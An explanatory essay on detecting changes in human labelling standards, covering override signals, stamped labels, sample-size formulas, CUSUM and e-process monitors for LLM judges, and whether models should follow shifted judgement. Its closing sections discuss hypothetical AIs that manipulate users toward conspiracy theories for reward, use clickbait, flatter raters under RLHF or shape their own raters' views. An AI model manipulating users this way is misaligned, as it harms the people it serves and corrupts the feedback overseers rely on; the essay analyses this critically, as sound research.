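Some researchers claim to track changes in the right labels without collecting new ones. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes doing this "vicariously", by watching where new items fall relative to the classifier's decision boundary. The proof covers this method too, so it can work only when the items change along with the labels. Such monitors assume that the two changes often happen together, as *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out. That assumption is sometimes reasonable.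 When a regulator approves a new medicine, patients start asking about it, and the right advice on older treatments may change as well. But if people keep opening letters with "Dear Sirs" while readers come to dislike it, a monitor that tracks only the letters won't detect the change.

### Overrides, complaints and disagreement

The proof does not apply to what people do with a model's outputs. A doctor who rejects a recommendation is applying today's standard, so rejections can become more common even if the cases stay the same. But they can also become more common for many other reasons.

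*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic. One alert warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Overrides of it rose sharply in April 2023, just after the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Interviews turned up causes other than the changed standard that this timing suggests. The alert's designers had meant it for infection-control administrators, but it went to bedside nurses, who felt it was outside their job. Many of those nurses were also new. The eight most-overridden alerts with steady trends had an average override rate of 95%, which leaves little room for a rise when the standard changes.

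An override doesn't always mean that the person disagrees. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure, most often because they wanted to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. The person can also be wrong. Reviewers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts inappropriate.

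Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes recording the expert's final answer as well as the override. If a model keeps recommending one treatment and experts keep choosing another, the record shows how they disagree. Tempest-Walters also warns of two biases. Experts may override more often when the screen shows a low quality score, and they check high-stakes cases more closely, which raises the override rate there even if the model is no worse.

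Written comments can explain an override. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) report in *Cranky comments* that clinicians' remarks exposed malfunctions in 26% of the active alert rules in their system. They recommend searching for irritable words as a low-effort way to find broken alerts. But a malfunction is usually a fault in the rule or the software, and most users write nothing useful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals typed a comment for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and that 68% of those comments were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

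Complaints mostly concern things that people can see. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that alerts that fail to appear are particularly hard to detect. Appeals against content moderation are similarly lopsided, because they come mainly from people whose posts the platform removed. If users become less tolerant of insults, a model with the old standard will leave up too many posts, and the number of appeals may even fall. The share of appeals that succeed is more informative than their number, since a reviewer has judged each post afresh, but people choose whether to appeal, so the appealed posts are not a fair sample.

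If a developer already has several people label each new item, rising disagreement among them can also signal that a standard is changing. Suppose 90% of raters once called a kind of joke acceptable. Two raters chosen at random would agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This probability falls to 0.50 when opinion is evenly split, then returns to 0.82 when only 10% find the joke acceptable. A developer who measured agreement only at the beginning and the end would see no change, although most raters had reversed their answer. Disagreement can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as harder items or tired raters.

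### Dated events

After a new guideline, a revised content policy or a change in an expert panel's membership, a developer knows which topic to check and from what date, often before any user complains. Dolin and colleagues list new medical guidelines as one cause of change in the relationship between inputs and labels, which input monitors miss. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies recommend a similar approach to input drift, in which a change in equipment, protocols or patient population can trigger a re-evaluation.

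Someone has to be responsible for noticing events such as a new guideline. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which no model can appear on clinicians' screens without a label giving the date of its last revalidation. If a guideline is newer than that date, the model is due for a check. The platform's designers also set the criteria for an update in advance, so the team doesn't have to argue about them afterwards.

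Events such as guideline revisions are an incomplete guide to when judgement has changed. Pathologists had begun to give prostate biopsies higher grades years before the 2005 conference changed the rules, so a developer who waited for the conference would have reacted late. Other changes, such as in what people find funny, are never officially announced. Many guideline revisions also leave most existing labels correct.

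### Stamping each label

When an event does occur, the developer has to find the labels it affects. This is easy only if each label is stamped with the date, the rater pool and the version of the instructions. Suppose a developer has 60,000 comparisons of responses, and a new policy allows graphic violence in fiction. Without stamps, any of the 60,000 could be out of date. If the stamps show that raters made 45,000 of them under earlier versions of the instructions, this change doesn't affect the other 15,000. If raters also recorded which rule decided each comparison, the developer might find that only 900 of the 45,000 depended on the violence rule.

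The date in the stamp helps when new evidence overturns an answer but the instructions haven't changed, for example when a trial finds a dangerous drug interaction. The rater pool makes it possible to isolate the labels of a badly trained team, which are a case of annotation drift. The instruction version should be the one the rater saw, because a labelling company may take weeks to switch all its raters to a new version.

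Tempest-Walters adds a rule that links each new category to the old one it split from, and each retired category to the one where its cases now belong. Analysts can then count old and new records together under the original category. This preserves long-term trends, but it can't recover a distinction that nobody recorded, such as which Grade Group an old Gleason score of 7 belongs to. Tempest-Walters has so far tried out only the framework's scoring part, on 19 fictional rheumatology cases, and not the rules for linking versions.

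A stamp shows which labels might be out of date. Someone still has to judge the 900 comparisons again, or a sample of them, to find out how many have reversed.

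## Monitoring with a small stream of fresh labels

A developer can also buy a few hundred new labels every week and compare them with the model's output. New labels reflect the current standard, so they can reveal a change in judgement that nobody announced and that left the inputs untouched. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide recent items into groups, or strata, such as established topics and new ones, and draw a random sample from each.
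2. Have current raters label the sample without seeing the model's output.
3. Calculate how often the model agrees with the raters, weighting each stratum by its share of all items.
4. Raise an alarm if agreement falls below a limit set in advance.

The weights matter because developers usually oversample the strata where they expect trouble. Suppose new topics make up 10% of traffic but half of a 300-item sample. If agreement is 70% on new topics and 82% on the rest, the unweighted average is 76%, but agreement across all traffic is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 82 = 80.8%. Oversampling also reduces precision, so this sample measures overall agreement only about as precisely as 190 items drawn at random.

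Raters who see an LLM judge's label first may accept it. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta avoids this when it evaluates chatbots that answer customers on behalf of businesses. An LLM judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, their label is final. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. This puts the best reviewers on the disputed cases, but if the judge and the first reviewer share an outdated standard, they will agree and the outdated label will become final.

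Lower agreement on new items may also come from input drift, so the sample should include some anchor items, whose frozen labels help separate the causes.

### How many labels to collect

The number of labels depends mainly on the smallest fall the developer wants to detect. If agreement was p₀ and has fallen to p₁, the required sample is

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

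The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 80% to 75%, the formula gives [(1.96 × 0.400 + 0.84 × 0.433) / 0.05]², or about 530 items.

| Items in the sample | Smallest fall from 80% that it detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12 points |
| 300 | 7 points |
| 530 | 5 points |
| 3,200 | 2 points |

A weekly sample of 300 is therefore enough to detect an overall fall of about 7 points. But if the developer splits the sample into three equal strata, they can detect a fall in any one stratum only if it is at least 12 points.

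The formula treats the old 80% as exactly known. If the developer estimates it from a sample as large as the new one, each sample needs about 1,090 items to detect the same 5-point fall.

Labelling errors further increase the number of labels needed. Luo and Gao measure these errors by the net detection rate, which is the share of real failures labelled as failures minus the share of good conversations labelled as failures. Suppose reviewers catch 75% of failures and mark 15% of good conversations as failures, for a net detection rate of 0.60. If the true failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the measured rate rises only from 21% to 27%. By the formula above, detecting this 6-point change takes about 380 labels, instead of 85 for the true 10-point change.

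The first such audit at Meta found that a set of LLM judges, in production for more than a year, detected failures caused by the chatbot no better than chance, with a net detection rate of −0.022. Nobody had noticed, and the judges' component-level measures all looked acceptable. By the last reported audit, the net detection rate had risen to 0.55. Reviewers, guidelines and judges all changed in the meantime, so the data don't show which change helped most.

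### Netflix's weekly check

Netflix has tested short explanations of why it recommends a title, for example that a holiday romance resembles another one the member watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the LLM judge that checks each explanation before anyone sees it. If an explanation fails any required criterion, a language model revises it up to three times, and Netflix drops it if it still fails. The system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, far too many for people to read.

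Each week Netflix draws about 300 of them for human review. The sample has fixed strata for explanations that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those that Netflix dropped, and it favours newly added titles. At least three raters label each explanation as a pass or a fail, and the majority label counts as correct. Kong and colleagues then score the judge on three measures:

- the share of bad explanations that it rejects
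- the share of good explanations that it passes
- the share of bad explanations that it rejects for the same reason as the raters

They score each rater against the majority in the same way. The judge passes if, on every measure,

judge's score ≥ average of the raters' scores − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

Suppose three raters score 94%, 90% and 86%. Their average is 90% and their standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge must score at least 82%. Kong and colleagues chose this rule over a fixed limit because raters also disagree more in a difficult week, which lowers the limit. They apply it to the whole sample and separately to new titles, where they expect problems to appear first.

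An alert starts an automatic revision of the judge's written criteria. The revision uses a benchmark that began with about 900 labelled explanations and grows by about 300 a week. A person has to approve the revised criteria, and Netflix keeps the old ones in case it needs to restore them.

No alert fired during a five-week test on tens of millions of members, so the automatic revision has never run in production. Kong and colleagues also note that their experiments lasted months, so they cannot say how the system would handle changes over years.

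The weekly review was still useful because people noticed problems the scores could miss. For example, some explanations compared two stand-up specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every criterion but were confusing to read. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines, and engineers retune the judge to match.

### Weaknesses of the Netflix rule

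A standard deviation estimated from three raters is very imprecise. If the raters score 89%, 90% and 91% one week, the limit is 88%. If they score 84%, 90% and 96% the next week, it is 78%. A judge that scores 85% would fail in the first week and pass in the second, although the raters average 90% in both.

This imprecision also causes false alarms. If scores follow a normal distribution, a judge as good as a typical rater would fall below a limit based on three raters about 11% of the time. The rate would drop to about 4% with ten raters, and to 2.3% if the limit were based on the true average and spread. Netflix uses at least three raters for each explanation and may have more across the whole sample.

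The comparison also favours the raters, because each one helps to decide the majority label. Suppose three raters and a judge each make independent errors on 10% of items. A rater disagrees with the majority only when both other raters disagree with that rater, which happens 9% of the time, so raters agree with the majority on 91% of items. The judge has no vote and agrees on 87.8%. With an error rate of 20%, the gap grows from about 3 points to 10. This makes the rule harder for the judge to pass, so the absence of alerts is somewhat reassuring. But Kong and colleagues do not report the weekly scores or limits, so we can't tell how close the judge came to failing.

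A fairer comparison leaves each rater out in turn. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares both the left-out rater and the LLM with the remaining raters, so neither is compared with a reference that includes its own labels. The test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and checks whether agreement among the labels falls.

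The test allows a small loss of agreement because LLM labels are much cheaper. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40, and by default the LLM may raise it by a tenth, to 0.44. About 100 items are often enough for the test. With the default prompt, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, so a developer should not assume that an LLM judge can replace a human rater.

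Neither test helps if the raters follow an outdated guideline. At Netflix, both the raters' instructions and the judge's criteria come from the guideline. If members came to dislike a kind of joke that the guideline permits, raters and judge would both keep passing it, and agreement would stay high. The rule can detect when the judge departs from the guideline, but it would miss this change in members' taste. A developer could check for such changes by asking a separate panel of users to judge part of the sample without the guideline.

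### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If a developer tests a separate sample every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Pooling all the labels so far and retesting them each day is also unreliable. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% with one test to 14.2% with five equally spaced tests, 37.4% with 100 and 53.0% with 1,000. It rises more slowly than with separate samples because successive tests share most of their data.

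Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial before it ends. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article* describes McPherson's solution of making each test stricter. In his example, ten tests at the 5% level gave an overall false-positive rate of nearly 20%, and lowering each test's level to 1.07% brought it back to 5%. This works when researchers plan the number of tests in advance, but monitoring a chatbot has no planned end. An ordinary test applied repeatedly to an endless stream will eventually raise a false alarm, as Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working*.

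### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

Factories have long used the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to detect small but lasting changes. As JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* explains, the chart adds up deviations from a target, ignores the first part of each one (the allowance, k), and signals when the total exceeds a limit, h. For a fall in agreement, the sum is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + target − agreement in week t − k)

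Suppose the target is 80%, k is 1 point and h is 8 points.

| Week | Agreement | Target − agreement − k | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 79% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 77% | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 76% | +3 | 5 |
| 5 | 78% | +1 | 6 |
| 6 | 76% | +3 | 9 (alarm) |

With 300 labels a week, agreement in a single week would have to fall below about 75.5% for the drop to be significant. No week's agreement fell that far, but the sum showed that most weeks were a little low.

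Developers can choose k and h based on the average run length, the average number of samples before an alarm. According to SAS, a statistics software company, the run length should be long when the process is on target and short after a shift. By a standard approximation, the settings in the example give a false alarm about once every 130 weeks and detect a lasting 3-point fall in about five weeks.

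The Page-Hinkley test is similar but compares each value with the average so far instead of a fixed target. Both methods make false alarms rarer, but neither limits the chance that one will ever occur.

### How an e-process works

An e-process does limit that chance. It tracks the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and, at each new label, bets that agreement has fallen. If agreement hasn't fallen, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the wealth should not grow in the long run. Large wealth is therefore evidence that agreement has fallen.

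Suppose agreement was 80% and the developer wants to detect a fall to 75%. A good bet multiplies the wealth by 0.75 / 0.80 = 0.9375 when the model agrees with the rater, and by 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25 when it disagrees. If agreement is still 80%, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1

If the model agrees with 98 of the next 140 labels (70%), the wealth is 0.9375⁹⁸ × 1.25⁴², or about 21. With 112 agreements (80%), it would be 0.38.

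The developer raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often anyone checks. This is Ville's inequality. It holds because gamblers who start with 1 in a fair game and stop on reaching 20 end with at most 1 on average. If more than 1 in 20 of them reached 20, that average would exceed 1.

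If agreement falls to exactly 75% at the start of monitoring, the alarm takes about 400 labels on average, although single runs vary widely. If agreement instead stays at 80% for the first 1,000 labels and then falls to 75%, the wealth will typically have shrunk to about 0.001 before the fall, and the alarm would take about 1,350 labels after it. Better versions adjust the size of each bet to the results so far, so they bet little while agreement seems stable.

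Protection against false alarms also slows detection somewhat. *Evidence Before Expansion* (2026) tests how a continually learning system should decide when to add a new specialist model. In its tests, an e-process gave no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect a change than an uncorrected monitor. Farran built an e-process that monitors whether a model's stated probabilities match the outcomes. On a standard benchmark, its detection rate was competitive with the best alternatives, but it was much slower when the change affected only part of the data.

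### Separating a changed product from a changed judge

When an LLM judge's scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses two e-processes to find out which. One tracks the product's scores, and the other tracks the judge's scores on anchor items that people labelled before monitoring began, since only a change in the judge can shift those scores.

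1. Li sets aside 200 anchors. After every five product items, the current judge scores one anchor chosen at random.
2. With all scores between 0 and 1, the gap between the judge's score y and the human label h is rescaled to g = (y − h + 1) / 2. A value of 0.5 means that they match.
3. Before monitoring starts, Li calculates the average gap over all the anchors, q. The judge may be harsher or more lenient than people from the start, and q allows for that.
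4. Each new gap updates the wealth. To test for a harsher judge, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(q − g), where λ is the size of the bet and depends only on earlier gaps. To test for a more lenient judge, the multiplier is 1 + λ(g − q).
5. The alarm threshold is 2R / α, where R is the number of rating scales and α is the permitted false-alarm rate. With five scales and α = 0.1, it is 100. The factor of 2 covers the two directions.

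Suppose q = 0.52, λ = 1, and the judge gives 0.50 to an anchor that people scored 0.75. Then g = 0.375, and the wealth grows by a factor of 1 + (0.52 − 0.375) = 1.145. If the judge matches the human label on the next anchor, g = 0.50 and the wealth grows by a factor of 1.02. At an average growth of 7.5% per anchor, the wealth would go from 1 to 100 in 64 anchors, or about 320 product items.

A harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, so the product alarm may sound first. Li therefore waits for a set number of further items, called the guard window. If the anchor alarm sounds before the window ends, Li concludes that the judge changed, and otherwise that the product did. A longer window gives the anchor alarm more time to sound but delays reports of real faults in the product.

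Li tested this on two public datasets, HelpSteer2 (chatbot responses) and TL;DR (summaries), using 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. One test replaced the judge with a newer, slightly more lenient model, and another gave the same model a stricter prompt. Li also ran two older methods on the same anchors, a calibrated Page-Hinkley test and a rolling-window z-test repeated after every observation. Li describes the repeated z-test as standard industry practice.

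| Result | E-process | Page-Hinkley | Rolling z-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms with no change, HelpSteer2 | 3% | 8% | 75% |
| False alarms with no change, TL;DR | 3% | 3% | 67% |
| Detected the newer judge, HelpSteer2 | 97% | 8% | 73% |
| Detected the newer judge, TL;DR | 83% | 40% | 83% |
| Median delay after the stricter prompt, HelpSteer2 | 370 items | 530 items | 138 items |

On HelpSteer2, the z-test raised 16 of its 60 alarms before the judge had changed. Its correct alarms came much faster, but a team that received false alarms on three-quarters of stable streams would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

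The verdicts were mostly correct when there were enough anchors. After the stricter prompt, a guard window of 50 items led to the wrong verdict in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs. A window of 300 reduced the number of wrong verdicts to 10 on HelpSteer2 and to none on TL;DR. In another test, with a large artificial shift in the judge, Li used only 50 anchors and scored one every 20 items. The product alarm usually sounded long before the anchor alarm, and the system attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

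The newer, more lenient judge was an easier case than it seems, because the product monitor reacts only to falling scores and so could never have flagged the product as the cause. The system also missed many real faults. When Li made the product worse on HelpSteer2 without changing the judge, the system was right in only 41 of 60 runs.

### Having people relabel the anchors

A developer can adapt this design to detect a change in human judgement by having current raters relabel the anchors. The e-process then tracks the difference between the new and old human labels. Li did not test this extension, and it needs several changes.

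The developer can calculate an LLM judge's starting gap exactly by having it score every anchor before monitoring begins. Human raters are inconsistent, so their starting point has to be the noise floor, which the developer can only estimate. Suppose raters relabel 200 yes-or-no anchors within days and change 10% of the labels. The true floor could easily be 13% or 14%. If the e-process used 10%, ordinary inconsistency might eventually raise an alarm. Testing whether more than 14% of the labels have changed would be safer.

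A test for a rise from 14% to 20% would multiply the wealth by 0.20 / 0.14 = 1.43 for each changed label and by 0.80 / 0.86 = 0.93 for each unchanged one. If raters now change 20% of the labels, the wealth would take about 220 relabelled anchors on average to reach an alarm threshold of 20. With ten anchors hidden in each week's sample, that is about 22 weeks. This may be acceptable for a change in social norms, but it is too slow for a new drug warning.

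Raters may also remember an anchor, so each rater should see it only once or after a long gap. Labels from the same week are not independent either. If one strict rater labels all of a week's anchors, the wealth can jump even though the standard has not changed, so the developer should spread the anchors randomly across many raters. An alarm may still come from annotation drift, so some long-serving raters should remain on the panel.

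Using both kinds of anchor check makes the results easier to interpret.

| Judge's gap from the old labels | Current raters' gap from the old labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | If the product's scores have fallen, the product or its inputs changed |
| Changed | Unchanged | The judge changed |
| Unchanged | Changed | The human standard or the labelling process changed, and the judge still follows the old labels |
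| Changed | Changed | Both changed, and only a direct comparison shows whether they still agree |

### Renewing the reference set

Once people's standard has changed, the old labels no longer show whether a judge is right. Li recommends periodically relabelling the anchors under the current standard and recalculating the starting gap, but does not specify how often.

Replacing the labels too often can hide a slow change. Suppose a monitor can detect a shift of 5 points and the standard moves by 1 point a quarter. If the developer replaces the labels and restarts the comparison every quarter, the monitor will never detect the change, even though the standard will have moved 12 points in three years. The developer should therefore keep the original labels after adding new ones and continue to compare current raters' judgements with the oldest set.

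Meta maintains two kinds of reference set. It continually updates one with reviewers' decisions on disputed cases, and uses it to test raters and assign them work. It keeps the other, labelled in line with experts, fixed so that engineers can compare successive versions of a judge. A set built from disputed cases is harder to label than ordinary traffic, so agreement on it will be lower than overall.

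Using reference labels to select raters can also hide a change in the standard. Meta hides some reference items in the ordinary work queue and tests raters every two weeks, which has led to more than 70 reassignments. This helps to find careless raters. But when a standard begins to change, the first raters to adopt the new one will also disagree with the reference labels, and reassigning them would remove the evidence of the change. Luo and Gao report that human labels at Meta eventually stopped disagreeing with the audit on any measure. They treat this as a sign that the audit was no longer informative, not that the reviewers had become perfect.

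### Tracking individual experts

Some methods follow each rater instead of the whole panel. Evidence on how much raters change is mixed. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) reports that crowdworkers' accuracy stayed almost constant for as long as they worked on a task. However, the study measured accuracy as agreement with the majority, so it does not rule out a change in standard that all the workers shared. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) reports that some workers' accuracy on a batch of tasks differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

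One response is to update the estimate of each worker's reliability after every task and give more weight to those who are currently reliable, as *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) proposes. Another is learning to defer, in which a system decides whether to answer a case itself or pass it to a human expert. Most such systems treat the expert's accuracy as constant. Mou and colleagues instead give the system a record of whether the expert's recent answers were correct, and train it to recognise how accuracy changes during a session.

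The researchers tested this on photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. Accuracy was 93.7% for one annotator, compared with 90.4% for a system that ignored time, and the gain for another was 0.9 points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from the learned pattern, since withholding the record of recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. That record mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

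The system learns whether an expert was right only on the cases it passes to that expert. If it stops consulting a tired radiologist, it can't detect that the radiologist has recovered. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) address this by having the system sometimes choose at random between answering and consulting any available expert. In one version, the share of cases handled this way falls to 10% by the 1,000th case and 1% by the millionth. This schedule suits a system that is still learning, but after a long stable period the system would be slow to detect a change in an expert.

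These methods were built to handle fatigue, practice and shifting expertise, and they judge each expert against an answer assumed to be correct. Mou and colleagues assume that the correct answer to a case never changes. When judgement drifts, that assumption can wrongly penalise experts. The pathologists who began giving prostate biopsies higher grades before the rules changed would have seemed less and less reliable, and a deferral system trained on the old grades would have sent them fewer cases.

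## Deciding whether the model should follow a change in judgement

Suppose current raters relabel 1,000 old comments and change 12% of the labels, far more than the noise floor explains. The developer still has to decide whether the model should follow the change. The raters may have learned that a harmless-looking phrase is a coded insult, in which case the old labels are wrong. They may have been exhausted, in which case the new labels are less reliable. Or they may have grown used to the platform's moderation, so their new labels partly copy the model's.

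| Cause of the change | Evidence that would support it | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | Raters who read about the new finding change their answer, and those who don't keep the old one | Relabel the affected items promptly |
| Considered revision of values | The change survives a hearing of both sides and is still there months later | Follow it, unless there is a stated reason to keep the older standard |
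| Fatigue | Rested raters give the old answer | Keep the old label |
| Passing fashion | The change fades over several rounds | Wait for more rounds |
| Changed rater pool | Long-serving raters keep the old answer, and new raters give the new one | Decide whom the labels should represent |
| Influence by the model | The change is larger among people randomly assigned to use the model | Look for the change in people who have not used it |

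To test whether new knowledge explains a change in judgement, the developer can show the new finding to a random half of the raters. Suppose the finding is a dangerous drug interaction, and 85% of the raters who read about it reject the old answer, compared with 40% of the others. The finding then accounts for the difference of 45 percentage points. Most of the uninformed raters still prefer the dangerous answer, so collecting new labels without telling raters about the finding would preserve the mistake.

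Asking raters for their reasons is cheaper but less reliable, because people partly form their preferences while answering. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence for this. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when they had no strong preference beforehand. A rater may therefore defend a label on a close pair with reasons that played no part in choosing it.

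Deliberation gives stronger evidence about whether the model should follow a change in judgement. Raters label an item privately, read the best case for each label, and label the item privately again a few weeks later. Half of them should read the two cases in the opposite order. If raters still give the new answer, tiredness and wording probably don't explain the change, but fashion could, because it can last longer than a few weeks.

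### Why labels cannot show whether a change is legitimate

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. One way to distinguish them is by how the change came about. Someone who comes to oppose a tax after reading arguments on both sides has had a fair chance to reach a different opinion, but someone who comes to oppose it after using an app that hid every argument in its favour has not.

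Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that those people endorse on reflection, based on good evidence and with limits on how far manipulation can push them. They also point out that influencing preferences is not always bad, since societies shape some on purpose, as in campaigns against smoking.

Carroll and colleagues use two invented examples to show that ratings alone cannot settle whether a model should follow a change in judgement. In the first, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Before he believes in them, he rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once he believes in them, those ratings become +100 and −100. In the second, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She dislikes the nudge while she is tired but wants it once she has energy.

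Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the ratings has to treat them the same way. A fuller description could distinguish them, though Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could record everything relevant. A developer can at least record what information raters had and whether they use the model.

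### Candidate targets

*Moral Change or Noise?* asks whether an AI should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two or none of these. Carroll and colleagues compare eight formal answers. Each one either rewards the AI for undesirable influence on the person in at least one example or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

The best argument for keeping the earlier judgement is that people sometimes want protection from their later selves. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. Keeping the earlier judgement also resists shifts that are plainly harmful. But it can make it harder for people to change. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing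 them to him and try to win him back if he loses interest. Keeping the earlier judgement also doesn't reliably prevent the AI from influencing people. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life, and an AI that serves his original ambition will push him into it and keep him there.

One reason to follow current judgement is that current users live with the results and often know more than earlier users did. But doing so can give the AI an incentive to change what users think. Suppose an AI can either leave a user, Bob, alone or show him a conspiracy theory, and each step is scored by Bob's judgement at the time. Over three steps, leaving him alone gives a total reward of 3 × 10 = 30, while showing him the theory each time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that planned only one or two steps ahead would leave him alone, but it might still learn to use clickbait, which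 brings immediate reward but loses the user's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF resembles training the model to satisfy the person's final judgement, an even more permissive target, because raters judge a response after reading it. Raters can therefore prefer a response because it flattered or misled them.

The philosopher Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends a weighting across times. Pettigrew compares a person to a company made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. The present self should decide by a weighted average of how all of them value each outcome:

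value of an outcome = sum over selves of (weight of that self × value that self gives the outcome)

Pettigrew includes only values in this average and takes beliefs about the facts from the present self alone. A developer who accepted this distinction would replace labels based on outdated evidence, and consider averaging only where people's values had changed.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, applies the average to governments that steer people towards choices that will change their values. Approval afterwards is not enough to justify the steering, which may itself have produced the approval. Even approval both before and after can mislead. Suppose someone without children values parenthood at 128 and a childless life at 120, but as a parent would value them at only 12 and 8. This person prefers parenthood at both times. If the present self has a weight of 3/4, however,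 parenthood is worth

3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99

Staying childless is worth 120, because in that life the person's values never change. Pettigrew concludes that the government should not steer this person towards parenthood. By the same reasoning, users could prefer having a chatbot to not having one, both before and after long use, and still be worse off with it.

The main weakness of this approach is that the weights are hard to set. Pettigrew lets the present self ignore a past self with morally abhorrent values, so somebody has to decide which old labels reflect such values. Many people have also never worked out how much their future selves should count.

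A very large value can also decide the result even when its weight is small. In Pettigrew's contrasting example, a person values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 after becoming a parent. Any weight above 1/30 on the future self is then enough to favour parenthood. An AI could pass the test in the same way by making people ecstatic about a change.

Feedback from 2022 and 2026 usually comes from different raters, not from the same people at two points in their lives. The two groups' rewards are also hard to average, because the gap between two responses' rewards in a Bradley-Terry model depends on how consistently raters choose as well as on how much they care.

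Judgement on reflection is the answer raters would give with full information, enough time and no lapses in reasoning. It is the best candidate for distinguishing changes that come from insight from those that come from fatigue or fashion, but nobody can observe it. Pettigrew also points out that experts disagree about which ways of thinking are irrational, for example about how heavily a person may rationally discount the future. A developer who guesses too freely at what raters would say on reflection may end up replacing the raters' judgement with the developer's own. A deliberating panel is a practical way to approximate judgement on reflection for a few hundred disputed items.

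Carroll and colleagues' most cautious target permits a policy only if every version of the person likes its results at least as much as the results of an AI that does nothing. Under this rule, the AI would leave both Bob and Diana alone. A developer could filter feedback in a similar way, training on items where earlier, current and reflective judgements agree and sending the rest for review.

Informed current judgement is easy to defend as the target for factual and clinical labels. The choice is more open for social norms, and the developer should state which target the labels represent.

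### When a model influences its own raters

People who label a model's outputs may also use the model every day. If it influences them, they will bring its style and opinions to the next round of labelling, and the developer will train those back into the model. Agreement measures only how closely the model matches its raters, so it can stay high while both move away from the judgements the raters would have made without the model's influence.

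Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments showing that AI can change opinions. In one, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. The second experiment shows that influence can improve people's judgement. Both experiments concern opinions rather than training labels, so they do not show how strongly models influence annotators.

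Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's judgements would have developed without the system. A developer can estimate this with an experiment. Suppose 60% of a group prefer answers written as bulleted lists. The developer asks a random half of the group to use an assistant that always writes lists, and the other half to avoid it. Six months later, 75% of the users prefer lists, compared with 62% of the non-users. The assistant accounts for 13 points of the users' 15-point increase. A developer who surveyed only users might have concluded that their tastes had changed without the assistant's influence.

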